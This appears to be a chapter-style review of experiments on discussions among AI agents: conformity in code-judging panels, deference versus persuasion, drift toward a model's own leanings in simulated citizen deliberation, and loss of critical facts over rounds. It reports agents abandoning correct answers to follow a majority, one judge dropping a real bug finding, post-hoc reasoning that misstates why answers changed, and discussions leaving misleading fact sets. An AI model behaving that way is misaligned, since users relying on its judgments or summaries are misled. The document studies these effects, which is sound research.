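Kaesberg and colleagues found that agents agree quickly under consensus rules, but that result alone doesn't show why. Suppose six agents start out split five to one on the basic income, and the sixth then joins the majority. It may have given in because it was outnumbered, as many of Asch's participants did, or a good argument may have convinced it. It may also have changed its answer independently, because similar models tend to reach the same answer, and make the same mistakes, when they reconsider a question. The final vote is the same in each case, so researchers separate these causes by controlling what each agent sees.

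### Seven judges and one round

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies whether 600 short programs were correct. A full set of tests showed which verdicts were right. The models first answered separately. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and answered again.

Shu could follow 291 programs through every round. The share of these with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and to 99.3% after three. The majority verdict's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, because discussion corrected two mistakes and introduced none.

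The group did lose a useful warning. At first its majority was wrong about 24 programs, but the judges were split on 16 of these, so anyone looking at the votes could see that something might be wrong. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and the judges were unanimous on all 22. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before the discussion, this could correct two mistakes. After one round it corrected none, because a single vote can overturn only a four-to-three split, and hardly any of those were left.

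When judges changed their verdict in the first round, they moved towards the majority they were shown 96.3% of the time. One judge that had found a real bug plainly deferred to the majority, dropping its objection and writing that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The 96.3% is weaker evidence of deference, because there were only two possible verdicts, so a dissenter that changed its verdict had to join the majority whatever its reason.

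### What the judges did without the discussion

To find out what the discussion contributed, Shu reran the next round from the judges' first verdicts with parts of it removed. The table compares the results on the 280 programs that had usable answers in every version.

| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
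| Nothing from other judges | 83.6% |
| The other judges' verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

In the version where judges saw nothing from one another, each was told to take a second careful look. Unanimity rose 79.6% as much as it did with full debate. On a second look, a judge may correct its own misreading, but one that correctly objected may switch to the mistake the other six made.

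Seeing the others' verdicts without their reasons produced 91.5% of the rise in unanimity. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). This small increase doesn't tell us how many judges the reasons convinced, since they may have persuaded some that would have changed their verdict anyway.

The random verdicts were meant to test whether judges follow a majority that carries no information about the program. In this version, 89.5% of changes went towards the random majority, and Shu concludes that judges follow the labels regardless of their content. But each fake verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real ones, so about 99% of the majorities shown were "correct". A judge that would have switched to "correct" anyway therefore almost always counts as a follower. The better evidence that labels matter is that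 judges agreed more after seeing real labels than after a second look without any.

### The programs that dropped out

Shu dropped a program from the study as soon as one judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed more than half of the 600 programs. Programs that closely divided the judges were more likely to be dropped. The judges had split four to three on 31.1% of the 277 programs lost in the first round of discussion, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The majority's first verdict was right on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others.

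One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but only 298 programs lasted to the end.

The results therefore mostly describe easy cases, in which one or two judges disagreed with the rest. A lone dissenter on an easy case is often mistaken and has good reason to give in. The study can't show whether the judges would have agreed as quickly on the programs that divided them most, which are more like the basic income question.

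### Why thinking alone had less effect in another study

Debate produced much more agreement than thinking alone in experiments by Batra and colleagues, who used three copies of a small model. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94–99% of the groups that debated were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members reconsidered alone.

Part of the contrast with Shu arises because Shu's percentages include programs on which the judges agreed from the start. When Batra and colleagues counted all 600 questions in their twelve-round test, the copies of Qwen3.5-9B were unanimous on 83.6% after reconsidering alone and 99.3% after debate, which is much closer to Shu's 83.6% and 93.9%. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the 159 programs that had split Shu's judges, at least 71% became unanimous after the judges reconsidered alone, about twice the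 36% that Batra and colleagues found.

Several differences in design could explain the rest:

- **Possible answers.** Shu's judges had two verdicts to choose from. Many of the questions that Batra and colleagues used had more options, so agents working alone had more ways to differ.
- **Randomness.** Shu set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects their wording, to 0. Batra and colleagues set it to 1, which makes an agent more likely to answer differently each time.
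- **Instructions.** Shu asked for a second careful look. Batra and colleagues sent the usual debate message with the other agents' answers removed.
- **Models.** Some models change their answers far more readily than others.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the last two explanations. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On questions from a broader exam where copies of a model had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, both without seeing any other answers. No experiment has varied all these features together, so their relative importance is unknown.

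Batra and colleagues also found that groups that began split two to one and became unanimous within three rounds adopted the pair's answer 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. That is only somewhat more than the 67% expected if each group had adopted the answer of one member chosen at random. For two of the three models, groups that ended up wrong had adopted the pair's answer about as often as groups that ended up right, so being in the majority helped an answer whether or not it was correct.

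### Separating deference from persuasion

Hao and colleagues came closest to separating the causes, because they tested the same agent in three ways from the same starting answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice exam questions. When they disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate tests, once after seeing nothing new, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The table places each of the 5,200 cases in the first row that fits.

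| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing the others | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers | 18.5% |
| Held firm both times, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing the reasoning | 9.4% |
| Showed some other pattern of change | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 32.4% |

The second row is the best estimate of deference and the third is the best estimate of persuasion, but both are rough. GPT-4o sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so some of the changes are due to chance. Because of the order of the rows, the third row also misses any persuasion of agents that would have changed their answers with less prompting.

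Deference sometimes helped. Of the 960 agents in the second row, 349 changed from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 changed from right to wrong, and the rest swapped one wrong answer for another. Giving some weight to four other opinions is reasonable if they are often right.

Persuasion was no more reliable. Of the 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning, 146 became right and 166 became wrong. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning, which took 57% more text.

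A false argument can make an agent more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o another agent's wrong answer to questions on which it had already seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time. Adding generic text that solved nothing raised this to 78%, and adding a plausible but false argument about the question instead raised it to 87%. The false argument was also the most effective version with Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Compared with the bare answer, the generic text made Qwen3-Plus more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to.

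Agents may also write their reasons after they have, in effect, decided. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes that followed debate already appeared in these early answers, compared with 22% of the changes that agents made alone. The other two models showed the same pattern. An agent's explanation for changing its mind is therefore weak evidence of why it did so.

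### Mistakes that agents share from the start

Similar models can also agree on a wrong answer without any contact. In Batra and colleagues' three-round test, copies of Qwen3.5-9B that reconsidered alone were unanimously wrong on 6.6% of questions, and debate raised this to 9.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.2%. For both models, the rate without debate was more than half the rate with it.

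Larger groups of small models behave similarly. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer difficult questions over three rounds. In some groups the copies debated, and in others each copy corrected its own work alone. In a third set, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tested whether extra text alone could change the answers.

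When Qwen2.5-7B agents answered hard exam questions alone, an average of 82% gave their group's most common answer, but that answer was right only 67% of the time, so the agents shared many mistakes. Debate raised agreement to 90% and lowered accuracy to 61%. When the agents read unrelated reasoning instead, agreement was about 81%, so the extra agreement came from what the other agents had written about the question and not just from having more to read.

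Debate can also reduce agreement. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, Ministral-3-8B agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. Agreement fell from 55% among agents working alone to 42% after debate, and accuracy fell from 48% to 21%. Debate seems to have confused these agents more than it led them to follow a majority.

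Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and call this sycophancy. That rate probably overstates deference, because many of the agents may have already held that answer. In the group with the 85.5% rate, only 12.9% of agents with a right answer gave it up.

### When a correct minority holds out or wins

A lone agent with the right answer usually fails to convince the others. Hao and colleagues showed an agent four other answers and varied how many were right. When none was right, the agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time. One right answer raised this to 14.0%, and two raised it to 61.2%. The second right answer made far more difference than the first, much as having one ally did for Asch's participants.

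Agents also have trouble keeping a right answer when no other agent shares it. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed strong and weak models in groups of three and found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This may partly be because strong models start with more right answers than wrong ones. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent had it. Isolation may not be the only cause, since agents are more often alone on hard questions, where they might have changed their answers anyway.

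Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents stick to their answers by telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct one. The agents still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Hao and colleagues urged the most conformist agents to think independently. Those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy didn't improve measurably.

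Correct minorities do better when the other agents are capable and can check the argument. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Agents discussed one character at a time. Agents that started a discussion in a wrong majority reached the right answer 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, and 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Reversals of a wrong majority were uncommon, but they contributed more to solving a puzzle than any other kind of change.

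Groups solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% afterwards. On eight-character puzzles, they went from 3% to 36%. This is the most favourable result for debate among these studies, which makes sense because agents can test each step of an argument against the characters' statements. But Wu and colleagues had no comparison group that worked through the characters again alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

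### What this means for questions of value

Researchers can check answers to coding tasks, exam questions and logic puzzles. Quick agreement on these can be a good sign, because agents that reason well should reach the same answer. The question of basic income has no answer key, so researchers can't tell which changes of position are corrections and which are errors.

Agents can defer to each other and share leanings even when a question has no right answer, so these tendencies could also produce agreement on questions of value, though results on code can't show how much. Batra and colleagues included moral and political questions in their tests. Compared with having each agent reconsider alone, debate raised the share of unanimous Qwen3.5-9B groups by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy, but by 20 on academic reasoning.

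Newer models changed their answers far less in Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The groups included GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. By the end, agents had kept their original option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group.

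The agents' stated agreement with one another's arguments was much easier to change than their positions. When told to seek common ground, they strongly agreed with 71–96% of the messages they answered. When told to test each position hard, they strongly agreed with only 10–19%, but their positions still rarely changed. Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose the other side's main conclusion. The agents they opposed changed their option 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

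This is good evidence that agents don't always give in to whatever they read. But it doesn't directly test majority pressure, since most of the detailed results come from pairs, and an agent has no reason to change its view if the other already shares it. With no instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they answered. Some of the agreement may therefore have existed before the discussion began, which would make it a product of the models.

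Differences in setup could also explain why agents held firm in one study and converged in the other. Batra and colleagues used smaller models and had each agent read complete answers from two others, while Qian's agents replied to one message at a time. Agents also seem more likely to keep a position once they have stated it. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 46% before the text it read included its own earlier answer, and 93% afterward.

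When an agent did change its option, it had usually conceded the other agent's point. In one case, the other agent explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. Qian suggests that such moments are rare because all the agents work from the same question and much the same knowledge. He proposes giving them different information instead of different tones. In the invented town, that would mean giving the wheelchair user's agent facts about the supplement that the other five don't have. The study did not test whether the others would then take those facts into account.

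## Where does a discussion among AI agents end up?

When agents do change their positions, the group could end up in any of four places. Suppose four of the invented town's six agents start in favour of the basic income and two against. If the group ends at the average of its starting views, support stays at about two-thirds. If it polarizes, as the like-minded groups in Colorado did, support rises towards six out of six. The agents may instead drift to the model prior, the position the language model takes when asked directly, with no persona and no discussion. Or, if the discussion is a good simulation, the group ends where real residents would have.

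If all six agents in a discussion end up in favour of a proposal, the group may have polarized, or the model behind them may have leaned that way all along. A single discussion isn't enough to determine which happened, so researchers start groups from different mixes of views, put the same question to the model without a persona, and compare the results with surveys of real people.

### The pull of the model

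Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements, on subjects from abortion to pizza, for five rounds. They measured each agent's agreement from −2 to +2 and fitted an equation to the changes. In a simplified form, an agent's opinion x changes in each round by

α(y − x) + β(b − x)

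Here y is the other agent's opinion, and b is the position the model pulls every agent towards on that topic. α is the strength of the other agent's influence, and β is the strength of the model's pull. The full equation also lets these effects fade over time, and includes a tendency to agree with any statement and a pull towards the first speaker's opinion.

Suppose the agents start at −2 and 0, with b = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.4. The first agent moves up by 0.4 because of its partner and by 1.2 because of the model, ending at −0.4. The second agent's two pulls cancel out, so it stays at 0. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4, and their average rises from −1 to −0.2. The whole rise comes from the model, because the agents' pulls on each other are equal and opposite. If β were zero, the average would stay at −1, much as it does in the theorem of Choi and colleagues. With the model's pull,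 the average moves toward b wherever the agents start.

For most of the six models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the largest influence on an agent's opinion was the model's pull toward a particular position, and the second largest was the other agent. That position largely matched the answer the model gave on its own. Opinions usually settled after one or two rounds, although two agents running on Grok 4.1 stayed about as far apart as they had started.

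*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this drift in political arguments. The researchers had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats discussing gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, alongside a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The third agent's ratings hardly changed, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards them. The partisans drifted the same way when the researchers removed the third agent. Even two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate, whereas Sunstein expects like-minded people to become more extreme.

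The researchers then trained another model, Mistral 7B, on answers it had written while playing a Republican, and repeated the debates with the same personas. On climate change and immigration, all the agents, including the Democrats, moved in the Republican direction. Only the model had changed, so this is good evidence that the model helps determine where the agents end up.

### Six models playing Korean citizens

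Those experiments used older models and did not test whether the agents would have drifted without one another. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six models, most of them recent. They had 640 personas, fictional Koreans with detailed life stories, choose privately between two policies on each of eight questions. The personas then talked in groups of six for three rounds and answered privately again after each round. They never saw these answers, not even their own.

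Groups of agents running the main model, GPT-6-sol, started out unanimously for a policy, evenly split or unanimously against it. On six of the seven questions that allowed this comparison, all three kinds of group ended with similar views, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. This is evidence against both averaging and polarization, because a unanimous group that changes sides has neither kept its average starting view nor moved further in the direction it already leaned. The exception was climate technology, where the starting mix still affected the outcome.

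The table shows the percentage of GPT-6-sol's answers that favoured the first of the two policies. The debate and "alone" columns are for groups that began evenly split. In the "alone" groups, each agent saw only its own past turns.

| Policies | Model without persona | Personas at first | After debate | After writing alone | Real public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over growth | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
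| Penalties over voluntary effort | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation over new energy sources | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 | 51 |
| More childcare over better teaching | 100 | 79 | 93 | 97 | 58 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Easier home loans over special access for families | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 53 |

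On most questions, the debates ended far from the real public's views, and they didn't always end at the model's default answer. Without a persona, the model almost never put climate adaptation first, but nearly all the debaters did. On renewables, the difference was reversed. On all seven questions, the debates ended on the side that most personas had chosen privately, so the endpoint is better described as the answer the model usually gives when it plays these personas.

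That answer is a poor guide to what Koreans think. The personas' initial answers differed from the real survey results by an average of 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the survey found one demographic group more favourable than another, the personas showed the same pattern in 49 and the opposite in 51.

The results for other models were less clear-cut. On childcare and teaching, GPT-4.1-mini's groups of six ended with an average of 6, 5.1 or 3 agents supporting the first policy, depending on how the groups had started. On housing, all its groups ended with around four agents supporting the first policy, although fewer than a quarter of its personas had chosen that policy and the model never chose it without a persona.

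### The same endpoint without a discussion

The "alone" column is close to the debate column on nearly every question. In five of the six models, agents that saw only their own past turns ended, on average, within half an agent (out of six) of those that debated. For the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the difference was somewhere between 0.16 and 0.68 of an agent. When GPT-6-sol's agents answered the survey again without writing anything, 16% of answers changed and the groups stayed close to an even split. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from agents writing out their own arguments.

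Debating with other agents still had some effect on individual groups. For GPT-6-sol, switching from writing alone to debate changed a group's result by an average of 0.32 agents more than repeating the writing alone did. On penalties versus voluntary effort, the only question that really divided the personas, the difference was 1.2 agents. Discussion may matter more where the model has no settled answer, though one question is weak evidence for that.

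One line in the first-round instructions, naming the side an agent was on, made a much bigger difference. Without it, 40–50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model. With it, only 0–27% did. Agents' own earlier turns also helped keep them on their side. When the researchers removed those turns from the text an agent read before the survey, many agents changed sides again.

A reader could not have told from the transcripts whether the agents were reconsidering their positions. On reasons, respect and responsiveness, two AI judges scored groups in which no agent changed sides at least as highly as groups in which 47% of agents did.

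### A real poll on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. Jang and colleagues recreated these stages with 498 agents per model. Each agent had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey, and the sample matched the panel's initial mix of opinions. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six.

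The table shows the percentage for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
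| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

The real panel's support for resuming stayed at about 59% during the deliberative session, while all six simulations ended with a majority for halting, though GPT-4.1-mini's was too narrow to mean much. The share of the panel that was undecided fell from 36% at the first survey to 3% at the last, and the people who made up their minds seem to have divided in much the same way as everyone else.

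The agents did not polarize. In five of the six models, debate moved them away from the side they had favoured after reading the summaries. The gap between the models' results also narrowed, from 60 points before they received the information to 18 points after the debate. The models may have been converging on a shared leaning, but the experiment can't confirm this because the researchers checked what the models knew about the panel's decision, not what the models themselves would prefer.

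All six models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction, so missing information about the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. Replacing the names of the plant and nearby places with fictional or general ones brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The agents in the simulated session had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the real panel had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. That could explain some of the difference between them at the end, but five of the six models already differed significantly from the panel before they had read anything.

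### One peer's argument and a visible majority

Jang and colleagues also gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's labelled source. GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides 93% of the time when the argument was labelled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's. For every model, agents changed sides less often when the argument was labelled as a participant's than when it had no label.

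The AI code judges, by contrast, moved towards the majority almost every time they changed a verdict. The two results may be compatible, because those judges saw six verdicts at once, whereas these agents saw one argument from one participant. An agent could give little weight to any single peer and still follow several that agree. Hao and colleagues similarly found that one other agent with the right answer had little effect, while two had a large effect.

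Agents in the debates on Korean policy also never saw a vote count. They read one another's speeches but had to work out who was on which side. This may be why even unanimous groups could drift to the opposite position. No experiment has varied both the label and the number of peers, so this explanation remains untested.

Discussions among AI agents can end in unanimous agreement more often than discussions among people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used AI agents to replay 100 real discussions of a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85% of the agent groups, or 96% with the model's reasoning mode on. When Shao replaced the puzzle's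 familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

When Shao hid the other agents' messages, unanimity fell from 87% to 31% without reasoning, and from 100% to 91% with it. Jang and colleagues ran their agents without reasoning, so those agents should resemble the ones that depended heavily on their peers. One possible reason for the conflict is that the card puzzle has many possible answers, so agents working alone can easily reach different ones. They are much less able to do so when choosing between two policies.

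### The search for polarization

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tried to reproduce the 1969 experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni, in which discussion made people's political attitudes more extreme. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and talked until they agreed. Polarization would have raised their starting average of 1.5, but over 24 runs it fell by 0.09 on average, and in 21 of them it ended between 1 and 2. In 12 earlier runs, the groups moved 0.58 points towards the middle.

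Liu and colleagues then added instructions based on explanations of polarization in people. Agents told to value saying what they thought over landing in the middle talked two and a half times as much but became no more extreme. Telling agents to be open to new arguments raised the average by 0.19 points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment used only three fairly small models, but its conditions were suitable for testing polarization because every group leaned the same way.

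*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 agents moved further towards extremes than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicts. But in that experiment, neutral agents faced others with a persistent bias, so they were responding to constant pressure from one side rather than strengthening a leaning the group already had.

The best evidence that a group can go beyond its members' starting views comes from moral dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared six models answering alone with pairs and trios of the same model that discussed each dilemma for six rounds. When the dilemma involved directly harming someone for the greater good, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models rated the act as more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in trios. Overall,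 the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and researchers attribute this to people paying closer attention to consequences. The AI models followed no single pattern. GPT-4.1's groups became more willing to break a moral rule when that gave the best result, while Llama 3.3's groups also became more favourable to some choices with worse results.

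This is a collective shift, but not necessarily group polarization, because the researchers measured movement towards accepting harm, whichever way the model leaned at first. They also compared six rounds of discussion with a single answer, not with six rounds of solitary writing. The Korean experiments suggest that solitary writing might have produced some of the shift.

### When the agents run on different models

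A group of different models has no single shared prior that it can drift towards. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 0.6% of the disputes it discussed with Gemini and 3.1% of those it discussed with Claude. Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28–41%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini resolved about 290 initial disagreements, and at least 284 of these ended on GPT-4.1's first verdict, so the group's answer was in effect that of the model that changed its verdict less often.

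The result was very different when the models took turns. If Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round nearly 90% of the time. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time. In a statistical model of all the discussions, seeing another model choose a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 8.7. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude.

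GPT-4.1 therefore rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but was easily influenced by other agents if it had not yet given one. This fits the finding that agents stick to what they have already said. It also means that speaking order can decide whose view wins, which is a form of domination. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each discussion only once and used models that are now old, so the sizes of these effects may be different in current models.

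### Which endpoint the evidence favours

The model's own tendencies predict where a discussion ends up better than the other three candidates do, if those tendencies include how the model answers when playing the personas. The moral dilemmas are the hardest result to explain this way, because groups of identical agents moved away from the answer each agent gave alone. But a model may settle on a different answer after writing at length than it gave in its first reply, as GPT-4.1-mini's answers on housing also suggest.

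The average of the starting views predicts the outcome well when agents have explicit positions. Liu and colleagues gave their agents numerical ratings, and the groups stayed near the average. In the Korean debates, naming each agent's side kept most evenly split groups close to three against three. The partisans in the experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues are an exception, because they drifted even though their life stories stated their views on all four issues. Older models may be worse at keeping to a role, and agents may also treat "you support this side" as an order and a life story as background.

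If a designer's persona for the wheelchair user in the invented town mentions only her wheelchair and disability supplement, the model fills in her opinion of the basic income. If the persona says that she opposes the plan unless the supplement stays, her agent will probably keep to that position, but only because the designer wrote it in. To find out what the discussion itself contributes, the designer could run each agent alone, then repeat the debate with the starting positions reversed.

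## What facts and reasons are lost when AI agents agree?

The wheelchair user opposes the plan because it replaces her $900 supplement with a $600 payment, and the designer can also write this reason into her persona. Her agent will almost certainly mention it in its first message. Three rounds later, the figures may have disappeared from every agent's messages, including her agent's, even if her agent still opposes the plan.

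### Following the facts through a discussion

Wan and colleagues, who reproduced the argument about the expired passport, measured this kind of loss with a test called DelibTrace. It covers 710 everyday disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories that raise a contested yes-or-no question. GPT-5 reduces each background to a list of facts, about 12 for a dispute and 16 for a news story, and marks as critical those that could influence the answer. The discussion then has three steps:

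1. Every agent gets a side to argue and one of four overlapping sets of facts, each of which one person might plausibly know.
2. Each agent writes a post that mentions all its facts.
3. For three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrite their own as a single paragraph. Their instructions ask them to keep their facts and the details of the event. After each round, GPT-5 checks which facts are left.

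Before the discussion, the agents' posts together contained nearly every critical fact. The table shows the percentage of these facts that at least one agent still mentioned later, in groups where all agents read each other's posts.

| Model | Disputes, round 1 | Disputes, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 46.5 | 65.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 92.9 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 64.8 |
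| Qwen 3.5 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 92.4 | 71.5 |

Wan and colleagues also arranged the agents in a chain or a tree, so that each read only its neighbours' posts. GPT-4.1 then lost even more, while the other two models lost about as much as before. Across all the arrangements, groups lost between 21.7% and just over 72% of the critical facts. Critical facts survived more often than the rest, so the agents did not drop facts at random.

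### How much of the loss comes from discussion?

When groups of GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news stories, they lost 67.8% of the critical facts. When each agent instead rewrote its own post three times without seeing any others, they lost 19.2%. Repeated rewriting therefore explains less than half of the loss, at least for this model.

The design makes lost facts hard to recover. In each round, an agent's prompt contains the question, its own last post and the posts it can read from others, but not its original list of facts. Once a fact has dropped out of every post, no agent can look it up again.

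Agents that work alone face the same problem, but they don't have to answer several other posts within one paragraph, so part of the gap could come from a lack of space. A control with unrelated text, like the one Bertalanič and Fortuna used, would show how much of the loss comes from having more to read.

The drive to agree is probably not the main reason facts are lost, since agents told to be stubborn lost them about as quickly. Designing a system to protect disagreement can therefore leave two groups of agents that still disagree but have lost the reasons for their positions.

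The choice of model matters more. When asked to describe 100 other news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen 3.5 and 146 for Gemini 3. A model that writes short summaries will tend to lose more facts whenever it has to rewrite a text repeatedly.

In a test on news stories, a group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a group of three different GPT models kept 35.7%. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing model families slows the loss without stopping it. But groups that ran only on Gemini 3 or only on Qwen 3.5 kept more than the mixed group. The mixed group's advantage over the GPT group may therefore come from including models that keep more detail, rather than from mixing families.

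### What the surviving facts add up to

The facts that survived were slightly more general than those that disappeared, a small shift toward blandness. GPT-5 rated the facts from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (a highly compressed statement), and surviving facts averaged 2.73 while lost ones averaged 2.33.

True facts can also mislead when others are missing. If the town's agents mention that every adult would get $600 but leave out that the $900 supplement would end, a reader will assume that the wheelchair user gains. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the facts that at least one agent still mentioned with the full set and judge whether they could significantly mislead readers. After one round, the remaining facts were misleading in 31% of disputes and 34% of news stories. After three rounds, they were misleading in 64.5% of disputes and 58.4% of news stories.

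Cases with fewer surviving facts were more often misleading, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 for disputes and −0.31 for news). Whether a case is misleading therefore seems to depend on which facts are lost as well as how many.

Wan and colleagues also tested verdicts, using disputes where nearly all people agreed and the model, reading the full background alone, had judged correctly. After agents discussed these disputes, their majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. Lost facts may have caused some of these errors, but dividing the facts among the agents and assigning them sides could have caused others.

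In 59–76% of the contested cases, depending on the model and the arrangement, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Guessing between yes and no would match about half the time. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion pulls agents towards the model's prior, as other experiments suggest. However, the model had read the whole background before it answered directly, so some matches may mean only that it and the agents responded to the same facts.

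### Useful summary and harmful loss

Every discussion leaves things out, and some omissions are harmless. A councillor doesn't need to know where the student in the town's debate works, for example. A summary is useful if people who read only the summary would understand and judge the choice much as they would after reading everything. An omission is harmful when the missing material would have changed their judgement, as with the wheelchair user's condition for supporting the town's plan and the burden that falls on her alone.

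Counting facts captures this distinction only roughly. An agent might replace the $600 payment and the $900 supplement with "she would be $300 a month worse off". This is shorter and arguably clearer, but DelibTrace has no way to give credit for combining facts well. It could count both original facts as lost, because GPT-5 was told to ignore facts that a text only partly supports.

GPT-5 also applied the label "critical" broadly, to about 64% of the facts in disputes and 52% of those in news stories, so a good answer could leave out several critical facts. When three annotators had to choose which of two facts was critical, their choices matched GPT-5's labels 77% of the time. They agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

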